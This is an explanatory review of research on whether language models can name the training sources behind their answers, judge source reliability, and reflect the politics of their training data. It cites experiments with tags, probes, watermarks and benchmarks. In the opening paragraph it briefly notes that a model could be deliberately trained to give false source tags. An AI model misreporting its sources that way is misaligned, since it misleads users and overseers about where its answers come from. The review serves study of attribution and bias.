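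The training lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 58.6% to 52.1%, and the Qwen model's from 70.1% to 68.7%. Mo and colleagues call this comparable performance, though Llama's loss of 6.5 points seems considerable. They compared the trained models with the original ones, so part of the loss may come from the five datasets rather than the tags. They also note that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags.

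### Documents, publishers and datasets

A document's name is much more useful to a reader than a dataset's, because the reader can open the document and check whether it supports the answer. If a chatbot named a page about magnesium, someone asking about cramps could see who published it and what it said. A medical dataset might contain advice from both careful and careless doctors, and a single rating for the whole set would hide the difference. A dataset's name may be more useful to a developer, since influence is often spread over many examples.

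The most useful unit for rating sources by reliability and politics is probably intermediate in size, such as a publisher or a website. *WASA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to name the provider of the data. The researchers gave each provider a watermark of ten invisible characters and inserted it into the provider's most distinctive sentences. The trained model writes these watermarks into its own text, and software reads them. In one experiment, each provider was a field of science with its own collection of papers.

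| Work | What the model names | Number of candidates | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Document | 100,000 | 47.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | Document | Tens of thousands | 24.4–32.6% |
| Lu and colleagues | Provider | 10 | 77.4% |
| Lu and colleagues | Provider | 100 | 49.9% |
| Mo and colleagues | Dataset | 5 | 95.7–95.9% |

These tests are too different for a fair ranking, but the number of candidates clearly matters. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time with five datasets and 1% of the time with 100 providers. The accuracy of Lu and colleagues' model fell steadily as they added providers, though with 100 of them the right one was among the model's top five choices 82.3% of the time. The web has millions of publishers, and Mo and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their tags would work for millions of overlapping sources.

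### Reading the source from hidden states

A model might hold information about a source that it doesn't report. Researchers can look for this information by training a probe, a small separate program, to predict it from the model's hidden states, which are its internal representations of the tokens. Probing leaves the model unchanged, so it works on models whose developers never used tags. Researchers still need the candidate documents and access to the hidden states.

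Park and Choi (2024), in *Identifying the Source of Generation for Large Language Models*, fed 100 Wikipedia articles into several models and trained probes to predict from the hidden states which article each token came from. The best probes used two neighbouring tokens at a time. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the probe identified the correct article for 94.1% of test tokens located between training tokens and 80.4% of those from later in the same articles. With 10,000 documents, a larger probe reached only 62% accuracy on the training tokens and 31% on the test tokens, although both figures were still rising when training ended.

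The probe can select only from the documents it trained on, so it can match a passage to unrelated books. Park and Choi had Llama 2 write a passage about how ChatGPT can improve a résumé, then applied a probe trained on 100 old books. Even when they kept only matches with a probability above 99%, the probe linked words in the passage to Dante's *Inferno* and a baseball guide. The high probabilities meant that these books resembled the passage more than the other books did, which is very weak evidence about where the passage came from.

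The problem arises because Park and Choi trained the probe on hidden states recorded while the model processed text they had supplied, not while it recalled something it had learned. The same procedure could teach a probe to recognise 100 articles that the model had never trained on, as long as their words and subjects differed. Earlier research on probes distinguishes information that a probe can decode from information that the model uses, and *READER* (2026), a paper on identifying which model wrote a text, repeats this distinction. For example, the probe could detect from a hidden state that a passage is about ancient Egypt and name the article on Egyptian gods, even if that article had not affected the model's answer.

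Probes may be more dependable for the easier question of whether an answer rests mainly on the text in the prompt or on the model's weights. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a simple probe to predict this. If a chatbot links to a hospital page about magnesium, such a probe could help show whether the page influenced the answer. It would not identify the training source responsible for an answer that came from the weights.

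### Whether the report reflects what shaped the answer

All of these systems learn to connect text with a label, so they could score well by learning only which label is most common for each topic. Suppose shops published 90% of the training pages about magnesium and journals published the other 10%. A model that named shops whenever magnesium came up would be right 90% of the time on questions drawn in the same proportions. But it would be wrong about every answer it had learned only from journals, and those may be the answers whose source a reader most needs to know.

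Mo and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. They also trained a separate model, with 1 billion parameters, to guess the dataset from the text of an answer alone, without access to the workings of the model that wrote it. It was right 98.0% of the time for the Llama model and 98.6% for the Qwen model, slightly better than the models' own reports. Since a separate model can score this high from the text, a high score is not evidence that a model can report on its own training.

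To rule out clues from style, Mo and colleagues turned medical questions and questions about misconceptions into multiple-choice ones that the model had to answer with a single letter. Its tags remained accurate, while the accuracy of methods that compared the answer with training text fell sharply. But those methods had only the letter to compare, whereas the model also had the question, and a medical question is enough to suggest the medical dataset. In another test, the researchers asked new questions about the fictional authors, and the models gave the right tag every time. All the questions about those authors belonged to the same dataset, so a model could also pass this test by looking up which dataset went with each author's name.

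A further test required the models to combine facts from two tagged sources. The Llama model named both sources at least once in ten attempts for 99.6% of the questions, but it answered only 30.1% of them correctly. It could evidently identify the relevant sources without being able to use their contents.

Figures that Mo and colleagues collected for another purpose are the strongest evidence against treating the tags as a record of influence. Before their training, the Qwen model already answered 77.1% of the hazardous science questions correctly. After training on that dataset, it answered 78.2% correctly and named the dataset as the source every time. Individual answers may have changed while the total stayed about the same, but most of the knowledge must have come from the model's original training, which had no tag. The model was naming the dataset that each question belonged to.

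Huang and colleagues' figures show something similar. After their model trained on the documents with titles, its accuracy on questions about scientific papers rose only from 65.9 to 66.6 out of 100, while the share of correct citations rose from 0.6% to 32.6%. The model seems to have learned to attach titles to answers it could largely give already. It may have encountered the same papers in its original training, in which case a title could still identify the right source. But the accuracy scores give little reason to think that the titled copies produced the answers.

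Some simpler shortcuts can be ruled out. Khalifa and colleagues checked whether their model chose identifiers from the surname in the question alone. For pairs of questions about different people with the same surname, its top ten choices had an average overlap of only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced the surnames with random numbers, its first choice was still right 39.8% of the time. Huang and colleagues were concerned that a model could pick a title by its meaning, which often works for Wikipedia because its titles usually name the subject. On the fictional documents, their model was right 55.9% of the time when the title closely matched the question and answer, and 40.0% when hundreds of other titles matched better. These models had therefore learned real links between facts and documents, but such a link can exist even when the document was not the reason for the answer.

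Three controls would help to separate a lookup from a report of influence. One is to have two sources state the same fact. A developer could invent a fact about magnesium and train three models that differ only in whether the fact appears in shop pages, journal pages or both. A lookup based on topic would give the same tag in all three models. A faithful report would name the source that contained the fact and, in the third model, would favour whichever source had more influence, perhaps because it repeated the fact more often.

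Another control is to swap the tags on a random tenth of the pages. Exchanging every shop tag with every journal tag would be less informative, because a model could learn to match topics to the new tags as easily as to the old ones. If a fact appears only on one page with a swapped tag, a model that guesses from the topic would tend to give the usual tag, while one that remembers the page would tend to give the swapped tag. Even a model that gives the swapped tag might remember only which tag went with the fact, and could have learned the fact itself in earlier training.

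To test influence directly, the developer retrains the model without the source it named and asks the question again. If several sources repeat the claim, the developer has to remove them together, as with the 1,000 pages that gave the same wrong dose. Repeating this test for many answers would show how often the named source affects the answer.

None of the main experiments in these papers includes any of the three controls. Khalifa and colleagues partly make up for this by using invented facts that each appeared in a single document, so a model that gives someone's date of birth and cites the right document has almost certainly named the one it learned from. However, that design can't show what the model would cite if one document supported an answer and another had influenced it.

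At this scale, a developer could run the controls by removing a source, repeating the training and comparing the answers, which would take much less computing than training a large model from scratch. Huang and colleagues' longest training run took 80 hours on four graphics processors, and their shortest for the same model took about 11.

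## What models learn about the reliability of sources

A correct source tag names the source, but the reader still needs to know how far to trust that source. A model that had learned which sources tend to be right could indicate how reliable a source is, or give the more reliable ones more weight when generating its answer.

### What reliability measures

Reliability, or how often a source's claims on a subject are true, also depends on the period:

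R(source, subject, period) = true claims / all checkable claims.

A source can be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. A pharmacy chain's website may give the correct dose for everything it sells and still exaggerate what the products do. Reliability can also change over time. A health magazine that checked its articles carefully in 2015 may now belong to a supplement company.

A reliable source can be wrong about a particular claim. If a source gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right, three in ten of its answers are false, and the score doesn't show which ones. It also matters how plausible the claim was to begin with. Suppose it had a 1% chance of being true before this source endorsed it. The chance is now

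(0.01 × 0.7) / (0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 0.023,

or 2.3%, so the claim is still very probably false.

Prestige is how highly people regard a source, and popularity is how many people read it. Both may correlate with reliability, since careful work can earn a good reputation and attract readers, but neither measures it. A famous hospital could leave an outdated dose on its website for years while a small patients' charity gives the right one. Models probably learn prestige and popularity more easily than reliability, because training text often mentions famous outlets but seldom records whether their claims turned out to be true.

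Checking a source's claims individually is slow, so researchers usually borrow ratings from services such as Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets on their factual reporting and political bias. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) used a score that combines ratings from several such services, which largely agree. Their agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that they rate outlets independently. A single grade also covers everything an outlet publishes, so it can't show whether a newspaper is more reliable on courts than on medicine. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that no large-scale ratings by subject exist.

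### Why copies are not extra witnesses

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and three news outlets report that it is true. Each gets 70% of such questions right, and they worked independently. An outlet would report the claim with probability 0.7 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, so each report multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3. Three reports turn even odds into

(0.7/0.3)³ = 12.7 to 1,

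which is a probability of 12.7/13.7, or about 0.93.

Suppose that two of the outlets reprinted the first one's report. They would have done so whether or not it was accurate, so the copies add no evidence and the probability that the claim is true stays at 0.70. A reader who mistook the copies for independent reports would put the chance of error at 7% instead of 30%.

Real outlets often fall between these cases. An editor who phones a doctor before reprinting a health story adds some evidence, while three reporters who work from the same press release will repeat its mistakes. The error from ignoring these shared origins grows quickly with the number of copies. If 999 of the 1,000 web pages with the wrong dose of magnesium had copied it from the other one, a reader who treated them all as independent would still be practically certain that the dose was right.

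### Learning reliability during training

Training text can contain evidence about reliability even when nobody has rated the sources. If an encyclopedia's statements help a model predict other documents and an anonymous forum's don't, the model could in principle come to learn more from the encyclopedia. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether this happens.

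In one experiment, researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings. Short definitions linked these aliases to the real names. A definition might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag standing for the source. The two tags were meaningless strings, so the model could learn which one to trust only from the experiment.

In the first stage of training, the model received definitions of aliases, along with questions and answers about them, such as what xyz did for a living. The answers always matched the definitions tagged as accurate and never matched those tagged as misleading. For example, an alias misleadingly defined as Socrates might come with answers about someone else. In the second stage, the model received definitions of new aliases, each with one of the two tags, but no questions. The researchers then tested it on questions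 about the new aliases, treating every definition as correct regardless of its tag.

The model did better on aliases that the accurate tag had introduced. Nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently, so the first stage must have changed how it learned from later text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions with fresh names and tags on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The gap between the tags was wider when the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias.

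They also varied how often each tag was accurate. When the good tag was right only half the time, the model ignored the tags, and it relied on them more as they became more informative. At 95% accuracy, it absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad one. The training answers contradicted those false definitions, so the tag's past accuracy had outweighed direct evidence about the claim.

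Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why, on direct questions about names, the model did better with definitions carrying a new tag than with those carrying the accurate tag. When they merged the two stages of training, it did better with the accurate tag. The main experiment is therefore better evidence that the misleading tag lost influence than that the accurate one gained any. The misleading tag was also wrong every time, unlike any real publisher, so the model may have learned to read it as "is not".

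In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) used less extreme sources and a much larger model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, each matching one outlet's version. The researchers defined an outlet's reliability as the proportion of these descriptions that matched its version. After training, they asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

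| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The figures are averages over five training runs. At 75% reliability, the model nearly always chose TechNews's version, rather than choosing it three times out of four. This strategy gets the most answers right, but the answers would contain no hint that about one in four is wrong. The 60% in the last row may be partly due to chance, or TechNews may sound like a better authority on chatbots.

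This experiment tested only whether the model could recall a description. Berglund and colleagues also tried to get models to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet had described, but their early results were inconclusive.

In both experiments, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the training text. If the descriptions without a source had all been false in the same way, the outlet that repeated the falsehood would have looked reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues make a similar point about real training data, where conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings can appear to support each other. A model that learns reliability from agreement therefore needs some way to give less weight to copies of the same claim.

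The basic result has been easy to reproduce on a modest scale. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found it in three other language models with up to 7 billion parameters, in questions about films and books, and in a small image-recognition network. Within one family of models, it first became noticeable at a billion parameters and grew with size. It weakened when the models trained on more examples per update, though they then did worse at everything. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reinterprets both experiments as cases of a model inferring how reliable a source is from facts scattered through its training data, but it does not replicate them. All this work used small artificial datasets, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say the next step is to test for the effect in the kind of data that real models train on.

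### Weighing sources that the model can see

Sources are easier to study when a model can read their names alongside their claims, as in retrieval. *Whose Facts Win?* gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and products. The tables in each pair differed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and came from different invented sources. The researchers measured how much the source names shifted the probability of each answer.

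Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All 13 favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Since the sources were invented and had no record of being right or wrong, these preferences can only reflect the standing of each type of source. Relying on standing may be a sensible starting point when nothing else is known, but it doesn't show that the models have learned which sources are reliable.

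The models also favoured repeated information. When a government table contradicted a table from a social media user, showing the user's table twice moved the models towards the user by an average of 30 percentage points, enough to reverse their preference for the government. Showing the table once under each of two users' names moved them by 34 points, but putting both names above a single table moved them by only 6. The shift depended mainly on how often the text appeared, and the number of people behind it made little difference. Telling the models to ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Extra training worked better, especially with an instruction to consider credibility, but the researchers tried it on only one small model.

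Preferring the better of two sources and recognising that a source is too poor to use are different abilities. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) studied both in *The SMeL Test*. They wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, imitating the style of particular websites, and labelled them with web addresses. In one example, an encyclopedia article gave an agency's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a piece of fan fiction recalled it as $9.5 billion. The researchers instructed the models to disregard untrustworthy documents.

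There were three tasks. In the first, the only relevant document was untrustworthy, and the model should have said it didn't know the answer. In the second, a good source and a bad one contradicted each other. In the third, the model wrote a summary from two documents that contained different facts, and any fact taken from the bad one counted as an error. The table gives the percentage of errors when the bad source was fan fiction and the good one, if any, was *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

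| Model | Fan fiction only | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| o3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the encyclopedia when it disagreed with the fan fiction story, yet it used the story in nearly half of its summaries and whenever it had no better source. It could evidently rank the sources, but in the summaries the story did not contradict anything, so its lower rank was no reason to leave it out. Gemini 2.5 Pro once wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. In these tests, models that reasoned in writing before answering generally did better, while larger models often did no better than smaller ones in the same family. These models are now old, and newer ones may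 do better.

### Misjudging a source and failing to act on the judgement

A model may give an unreliable website too much weight because it hasn't learned that the site is unreliable, or because it has learned this but uses the site's claim anyway. Learn2Discern, a benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues, separates these two failures. The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in a given country in 1984. They then told the model that a named news site gave a particular figure and asked for an updated answer. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and the 132 sites varied in reliability and popularity.

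A model that weighed its sources well would change its answer more for a more reliable site. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the rank correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability was only 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the site's popularity. Pooling questions about very different quantities could weaken such correlations, but even with the same question and the same error in the figure, models changed their answers more for the more reliable of two sites just 51 or 52% of the time.

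The researchers then had the models rate each site before answering. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outside ratings, so they were informative but imperfect. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.46 with the model's own rating, so the models often didn't follow their own ratings. Asking for a rating first raised the correlation between the size of the change and outside reliability to 0.09, which is still very low.

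Models' apparent indifference to sources may be partly justified. A model that already knows the answer should keep it whatever a newspaper reports, and GPT-5 kept its correct answers 92% of the time. Newer and larger models were better at telling whether a figure would bring them closer to the truth, but they were no better at giving more weight to reliable sites, which is harder to excuse.

These two failures need different remedies, because better information about sources would correct a misjudgement but won't help a model that doesn't use the information it has. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models use such information by labelling every document as high, medium or low in credibility, so that the model didn't have to judge this itself. On a news quiz where at least half of the supplied articles were fake, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters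 scored 0.20 without the labels and 0.32 with them. A version fine-tuned to use such labels scored 0.61. Its training labels had reflected a document's relevance to the question, while the quiz labels also reflected the source's reliability. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to follow labels regardless of their basis, which helps only if someone else labels the documents correctly.

A model may give some people less credit than others even when the prompt states how reliable each source is. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a test with sources whose stated reliability was 0.8. Overall, the model credited sources described as white with a reliability of 0.78 and sources described as Black with 0.69. The difference arose because the model declined to hear from Black sources 46% of the time, compared with 9% for white sources. When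 it did hear from a Black source, it trusted that source slightly more than a white one, so an audit that measured only trust in the sources heard would have missed this bias.

### Whether trust stays within its subject

Reliability varies by subject, so a good record on one topic should count for less on another. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested six models on this with a story about an invented village. Two villagers forecast the river's level each week for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times, and the models saw the full record. Each model then rated how likely various claims were to be true when one villager or the other endorsed them.

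On new river forecasts, every model gave more credence to the better forecaster, by 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100. If a forecast starts at even odds, the records justify a gap of about 40 points, because a forecaster who is right 90% of the time raises the probability to 90% and one who is right half the time leaves it at 50%. Two of the six models came close to that gap. These results are much better than those on Learn2Discern, perhaps because the record was in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall a newspaper's reputation.

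The villagers also endorsed explanations for local events, such as a recurring fever. Some blamed a natural cause, like nearby goat pens, and others blamed spirits. Five of the models favoured the better forecaster by 18 to 30 points on natural causes and by less than 6 on spirits. The sixth, a Llama model, hardly used the villagers' forecasting records when judging claims other than forecasts.

The models gave the spirit explanations very low ratings when nobody endorsed them, but this doesn't fully explain the small gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rating without an endorsement was about 5%. If it had treated the forecasting record as relevant, an endorsement from the better forecaster should have raised that to about 32%, but it had no such effect. When Guan changed the story so that the villagers lived in a world with spirits, the difference between natural and spiritual claims remained in four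 of the five models.

It's reasonable not to treat a river forecaster as an authority on spirits, but trusting the same person's views on disease is more questionable. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave the better forecaster about as much extra credence on the causes of local events as on the river. Someone who observes rivers carefully may be careful about other things too, but 20 river forecasts are weak evidence of whether that person understands fevers. A model that made the same mistake with real sources might trust a pharmacy chain's claims about what magnesium does because the chain gets its doses right.

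Guan also found that models can judge a speaker by how well the speaker's role fits the statement. People in 24 countries had rated vague spiritual statements as more credible when they came from a physicist than from a spiritual leader. The models favored the spiritual leader in ten of twelve comparisons. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, leaving them just as meaningless, the models mostly switched to favoring the physicist.

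### A credibility estimate inside the model

The Learn2Discern ratings suggest that models contain some information about which outlets are credible. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) looked for where an estimate of credibility forms in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. They made screenshots of six news articles on uncontroversial subjects under the names of eight British and American outlets. They asked the model whether each screenshot was a credible, trustworthy news source, then subtracted its internal score for "No" from its score for "Yes".

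In the main model, the result ranged from +6.32 for *The New York Times* to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*. The order closely matched Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings (correlation 0.88). Showing an outlet's logo without its name produced a similar order.

To find where the model forms this estimate, Liao and Cao ran the model on a page from the *Daily Mail* and copied its internal state at one layer into a run on the same article from the *National Enquirer*. If that layer carried the estimate, the *Enquirer*'s score should have moved towards the *Mail*'s. Copying from the early layers had almost no effect, but the effect began sharply at layer 19 of 28 and was strong by layer 21. A model from another family showed the same pattern at about the same relative depth. They also found an internal direction, a pattern of activity, that they could strengthen or weaken to change the scores. This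 shows that the model uses the information, which a probe cannot show. Changing the direction also worked on seven outlets that they had not used to find it, though less strongly.

But the correlation of 0.88 comes from only eight outlets, and its confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00, so the true agreement could be weak. It also depends on a single rating service, which Liao and Cao describe as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. The model gave the *Daily Mail* a positive score, although the service rates its credibility as low. With so few outlets, the study also can't separate reliability from prestige, since *The New York Times* and the BBC are both reliable and prestigious.

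Liao and Cao also used two versions of each article, one well sourced and one that relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The outlet affected the credibility score about 1.8 times as much as the article's quality did, which they regard as a failure to weigh evidence. However, they asked the model about the news source. A single article is weak evidence about a whole newspaper, so a reader could reasonably give the same answer after a good article as after a bad one. Showing that the outlet's name overrides the evidence would require asking the model whether the article's claims are true.

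### Knowledge without labels

All the tests on named sources show the model the source's name. When a chatbot answers a question about leg cramps from its weights, it is given no web address. A source's reliability can then affect the answer in two main ways. The model may have learned more from reliable text during training, or it may retain enough about where a claim came from to judge it when answering.

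The experiments with tags are evidence for the first of these. Their test questions did not name a source, but the answers favoured what the more reliable source had stated. Reliability can therefore affect parametric knowledge if the training text contains source tags. Ordinary training text mostly lacks them, and Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models must distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. Their results are consistent with this, since GPT-4o made more errors when both documents were real news articles, which resemble each other, than it did on average with the invented documents.

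*Formality is Favored* (2024) comes closest to testing unlabelled knowledge directly. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies that contradicted one another and were written in different styles. The models learned faster from text that resembled newspapers or scientific reports, and afterwards assigned a higher probability to its version of the facts. The paper attributes this to models recognising features that tend to go with agreement between documents, and using them to select what to learn. That would be a rough way of judging sources by style, which a dishonest seller can imitate.

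There is less evidence that models remember where a claim came from. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe to predict which tag had introduced an alias from the model's internal state as it processed a question about that alias. The probe did no better than guessing with their usual word order, but it succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definition. A source tag can therefore affect what a model learns without leaving a trace that a simple probe can find, and such a model may be unable to report why it favours one claim over another.

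Copies are also a problem because each one pushes the weights in much the same direction, and the basic training procedure doesn't check whether pages are independent. Developers can delete exact duplicates before training, but reworded copies are harder to catch. Meeus and colleagues found that models learn a text better when the training data includes near-copies of it. A false claim about magnesium that hundreds of shops have copied could therefore influence a model more than a careful trial report, even if the model would choose the report when given both pages side by side.

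Models' skill with labelled sources probably carries over only in part. Much of it seems to depend on reasoning before answering, when a model can write out that fan fiction isn't factual. Such reasoning could help a chatbot identify doubtful claims it recalls, for instance by recognising that a promise of relief within two weeks sounds like advertising, but it can't change what the model has already learned. In Learn2Discern, newer and larger models got better at recognising true figures but not at judging the reliability of sites, which suggests that knowledge and source judgement can develop separately.

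To test whether skill at weighing labelled sources carries over to questions that name no source, researchers could train several models on invented facts from two publishers, one more accurate than the other, and then ask about the facts on which the publishers disagree. The skill carries over if the models that weigh labelled sources best also give the more accurate publisher's answers. Both publishers would have to write in the same style, or the models could succeed by favouring formal prose. The test should also vary how many copies of each claim appear, because a model that gives the more accurate publisher's answer when each claim appears once may give the other publisher's answer when that answer appears ten times.

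## Politically aligned and neutral sources

A source can be accurate in everything it publishes and still mislead people by what it leaves out. Suppose ten politicians from each of two parties took bribes last year, and a newspaper reported nine of the cases from party A and one from party B. All ten stories were true, so the paper's reliability is 100%. But a model that learned about bribery only from this paper would associate it with party A nine times out of ten, when the real share is half. Another paper that covered both parties equally but got three stories in ten wrong would be 70% reliable and politically neutral.

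Alignment and reliability can therefore vary independently, although they may be related in practice, for example if editors check a story less carefully when it suits their side. Removing false statements from the training data would not change the first paper's text, which contains none.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

People who call a source neutral may mean that it is independent of any party or government, that it balances the two sides of a dispute, or that it follows the evidence even when the evidence favours one side. A source can be neutral in one of these senses but not the others.

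| Example | Independent | Balanced | Faithful to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state broadcaster's accurate weather report | No | Nothing to balance | Yes |
| A partisan newspaper's true scoop | Yes, if no party controls it | No | Yes |
| An independent magazine's article giving equal space to both sides of a settled question | Yes | Yes | No |

Independence matters most on subjects where whoever controls the source has something at stake. For example, a government that controls a broadcaster gains nothing from falsifying a routine weather forecast, so listeners have little reason to doubt it. Labelling the broadcaster "state-controlled" would be correct, but it would make the forecast look less trustworthy than it is. The label would be useful if the government had neglected the flood defences, because it might then want to play down a coming storm.

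Suppose the partisan newspaper supports party A and obtains genuine bank records showing that a minister from party B took bribes. The story is good evidence against the minister but poor evidence that party B is more corrupt than party A, since the editors might have ignored similar records about a minister from their own side. A model could safely learn from this newspaper that the minister took bribes, but not how common corruption is in each party.

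A magazine article on whether the measles vaccine causes autism might give each side equal space, although large studies have found no link. A model trained on many such articles could learn to treat the question as open. Equal space is better suited to disputes about values, such as how heavily to tax inheritance, because evidence alone can't settle them.

Even independence can be hard to establish. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference of quotation propagation* sorts news outlets into state-controlled, independent and "state-agenda", meaning outlets that the state doesn't run directly but whose ties to it lead them to advance its agenda. The study estimates how often outlets use a quotation because state media used it first. When Radio Echo Moscow, an independent station, used a quotation after Russian state media had, the study attributes 24.7%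 of those cases to state media's influence. This doesn't show that the station shared the government's views, since it may have quoted officials to criticise them. But a model trained on its broadcasts would still learn many of the statements that state media chose to circulate.

### Political positions in training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the politics of training text with the politics of the models trained on it. They studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, open model families whose training datasets do not overlap.

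The researchers drew random samples of 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each pretraining dataset. Two language models then classified every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, based on its vocabulary, positions and omissions. The instructions gave "estate tax" as an example of a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. "Neutral" covered everything without a clear lean, so a recipe and a centrist editorial would get the same label. The researchers grouped apolitical text with political text that has no slant because even experts can't consistently separate them. Of the three senses of neutrality, this label comes closest to balance, and it does not show who controls a source or whether its claims are true.

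About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral. Among the rest, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. OLMo 3's post-training data had a smaller share of political documents, but the left-to-right ratios were higher, at 6.28 and 4.46 to 1.

To see what positions the political documents took, the researchers had another model judge whether each one supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. A dataset's stance on a policy was

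stance = (S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents in favour and O the number against. If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. Two people also labelled 200 documents by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.89 on environmental protection but only 0.48 on restrictive financial policy. Some of the dataset scores therefore rest on categories that people themselves find hard to apply.

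To measure the models' own stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party, such as the statement that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each model responded to every statement 2,160 times, under varied wordings and instructions, and the researchers averaged its responses into a score for each of eight policies. They then correlated these scores with the eight scores for the training data.

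| Model | Training data compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Main pretraining text | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base | Later, more filtered pretraining text | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after training on example conversations | Those conversations | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after training on preferences | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 final version | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
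| Falcon 2 | Pretraining text | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | Pretraining text | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The study's main correlation of 0.88 is the average of these seven figures, five of which come from OLMo 3. Averaging within each model family first would give 0.82. Pythia gave many invalid answers, and the interval for its correlation includes zero.

### What eight points can support

With eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Six of the seven correlations do, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation if the eight policies count as separate evidence. But the policies overlap heavily, because people who favour a larger welfare state also tend to favour environmental protection and oppose limits on migration.

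A model and a dataset can correlate very highly just by being on the same side of each issue. Suppose a dataset supports four policies with scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, and opposes four others with scores of -0.6, -0.4, -0.6 and -0.4. A model scores the first four 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and the other four -0.6, -0.6, -0.4 and -0.4. Within each group of four, the strength of the model's views is uncorrelated with the strength of the dataset's. Yet the correlation over all eight is 2.00/2.08, or 0.96. Almost any left-leaning model would therefore correlate strongly with almost any left-leaning dataset.

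The four pretraining datasets also resembled one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon 2's answers would probably match Pythia's training text nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that their results do not establish cause. The figures support the conclusion that these models and their training data lean the same way, but cannot show which dataset shaped a model's political leaning or how much its answers would change if the data changed. A better test would use many narrow issues, including some on which the datasets disagree, and check whether each model's answers match its own training data.

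Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used an American survey about 32 Supreme Court cases, with at least 1,500 respondents per case. One case concerned whether states could ban religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Court ruled against the ban, and 53.6% of respondents agreed, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats. The researchers had eight models answer each question 30 times. They also searched five public training datasets for documents about each case and had a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters rate how strongly each document supported the ruling.

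Only two of the models, both versions of OLMo, had trained on Dolma, the exact dataset the researchers examined. Their answers correlated with Dolma's stances at 0.57 and 0.63. The higher figure means that the dataset's stances account for about 40% of the variation in that model's answers across cases. Neither version correlated significantly with the survey respondents, and a statistical test confirmed that both matched Dolma more closely than the public, the Democrats or the Republicans.

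However, the two versions also matched datasets on which they had not trained, as did GPT-4o, whose training data is secret. This suggests that models resemble web text in general. For the Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.53 with a dataset like its own and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, too small a difference to show which it matched better. This model had also rated the documents, so its political bias may have affected both sides of the comparison.

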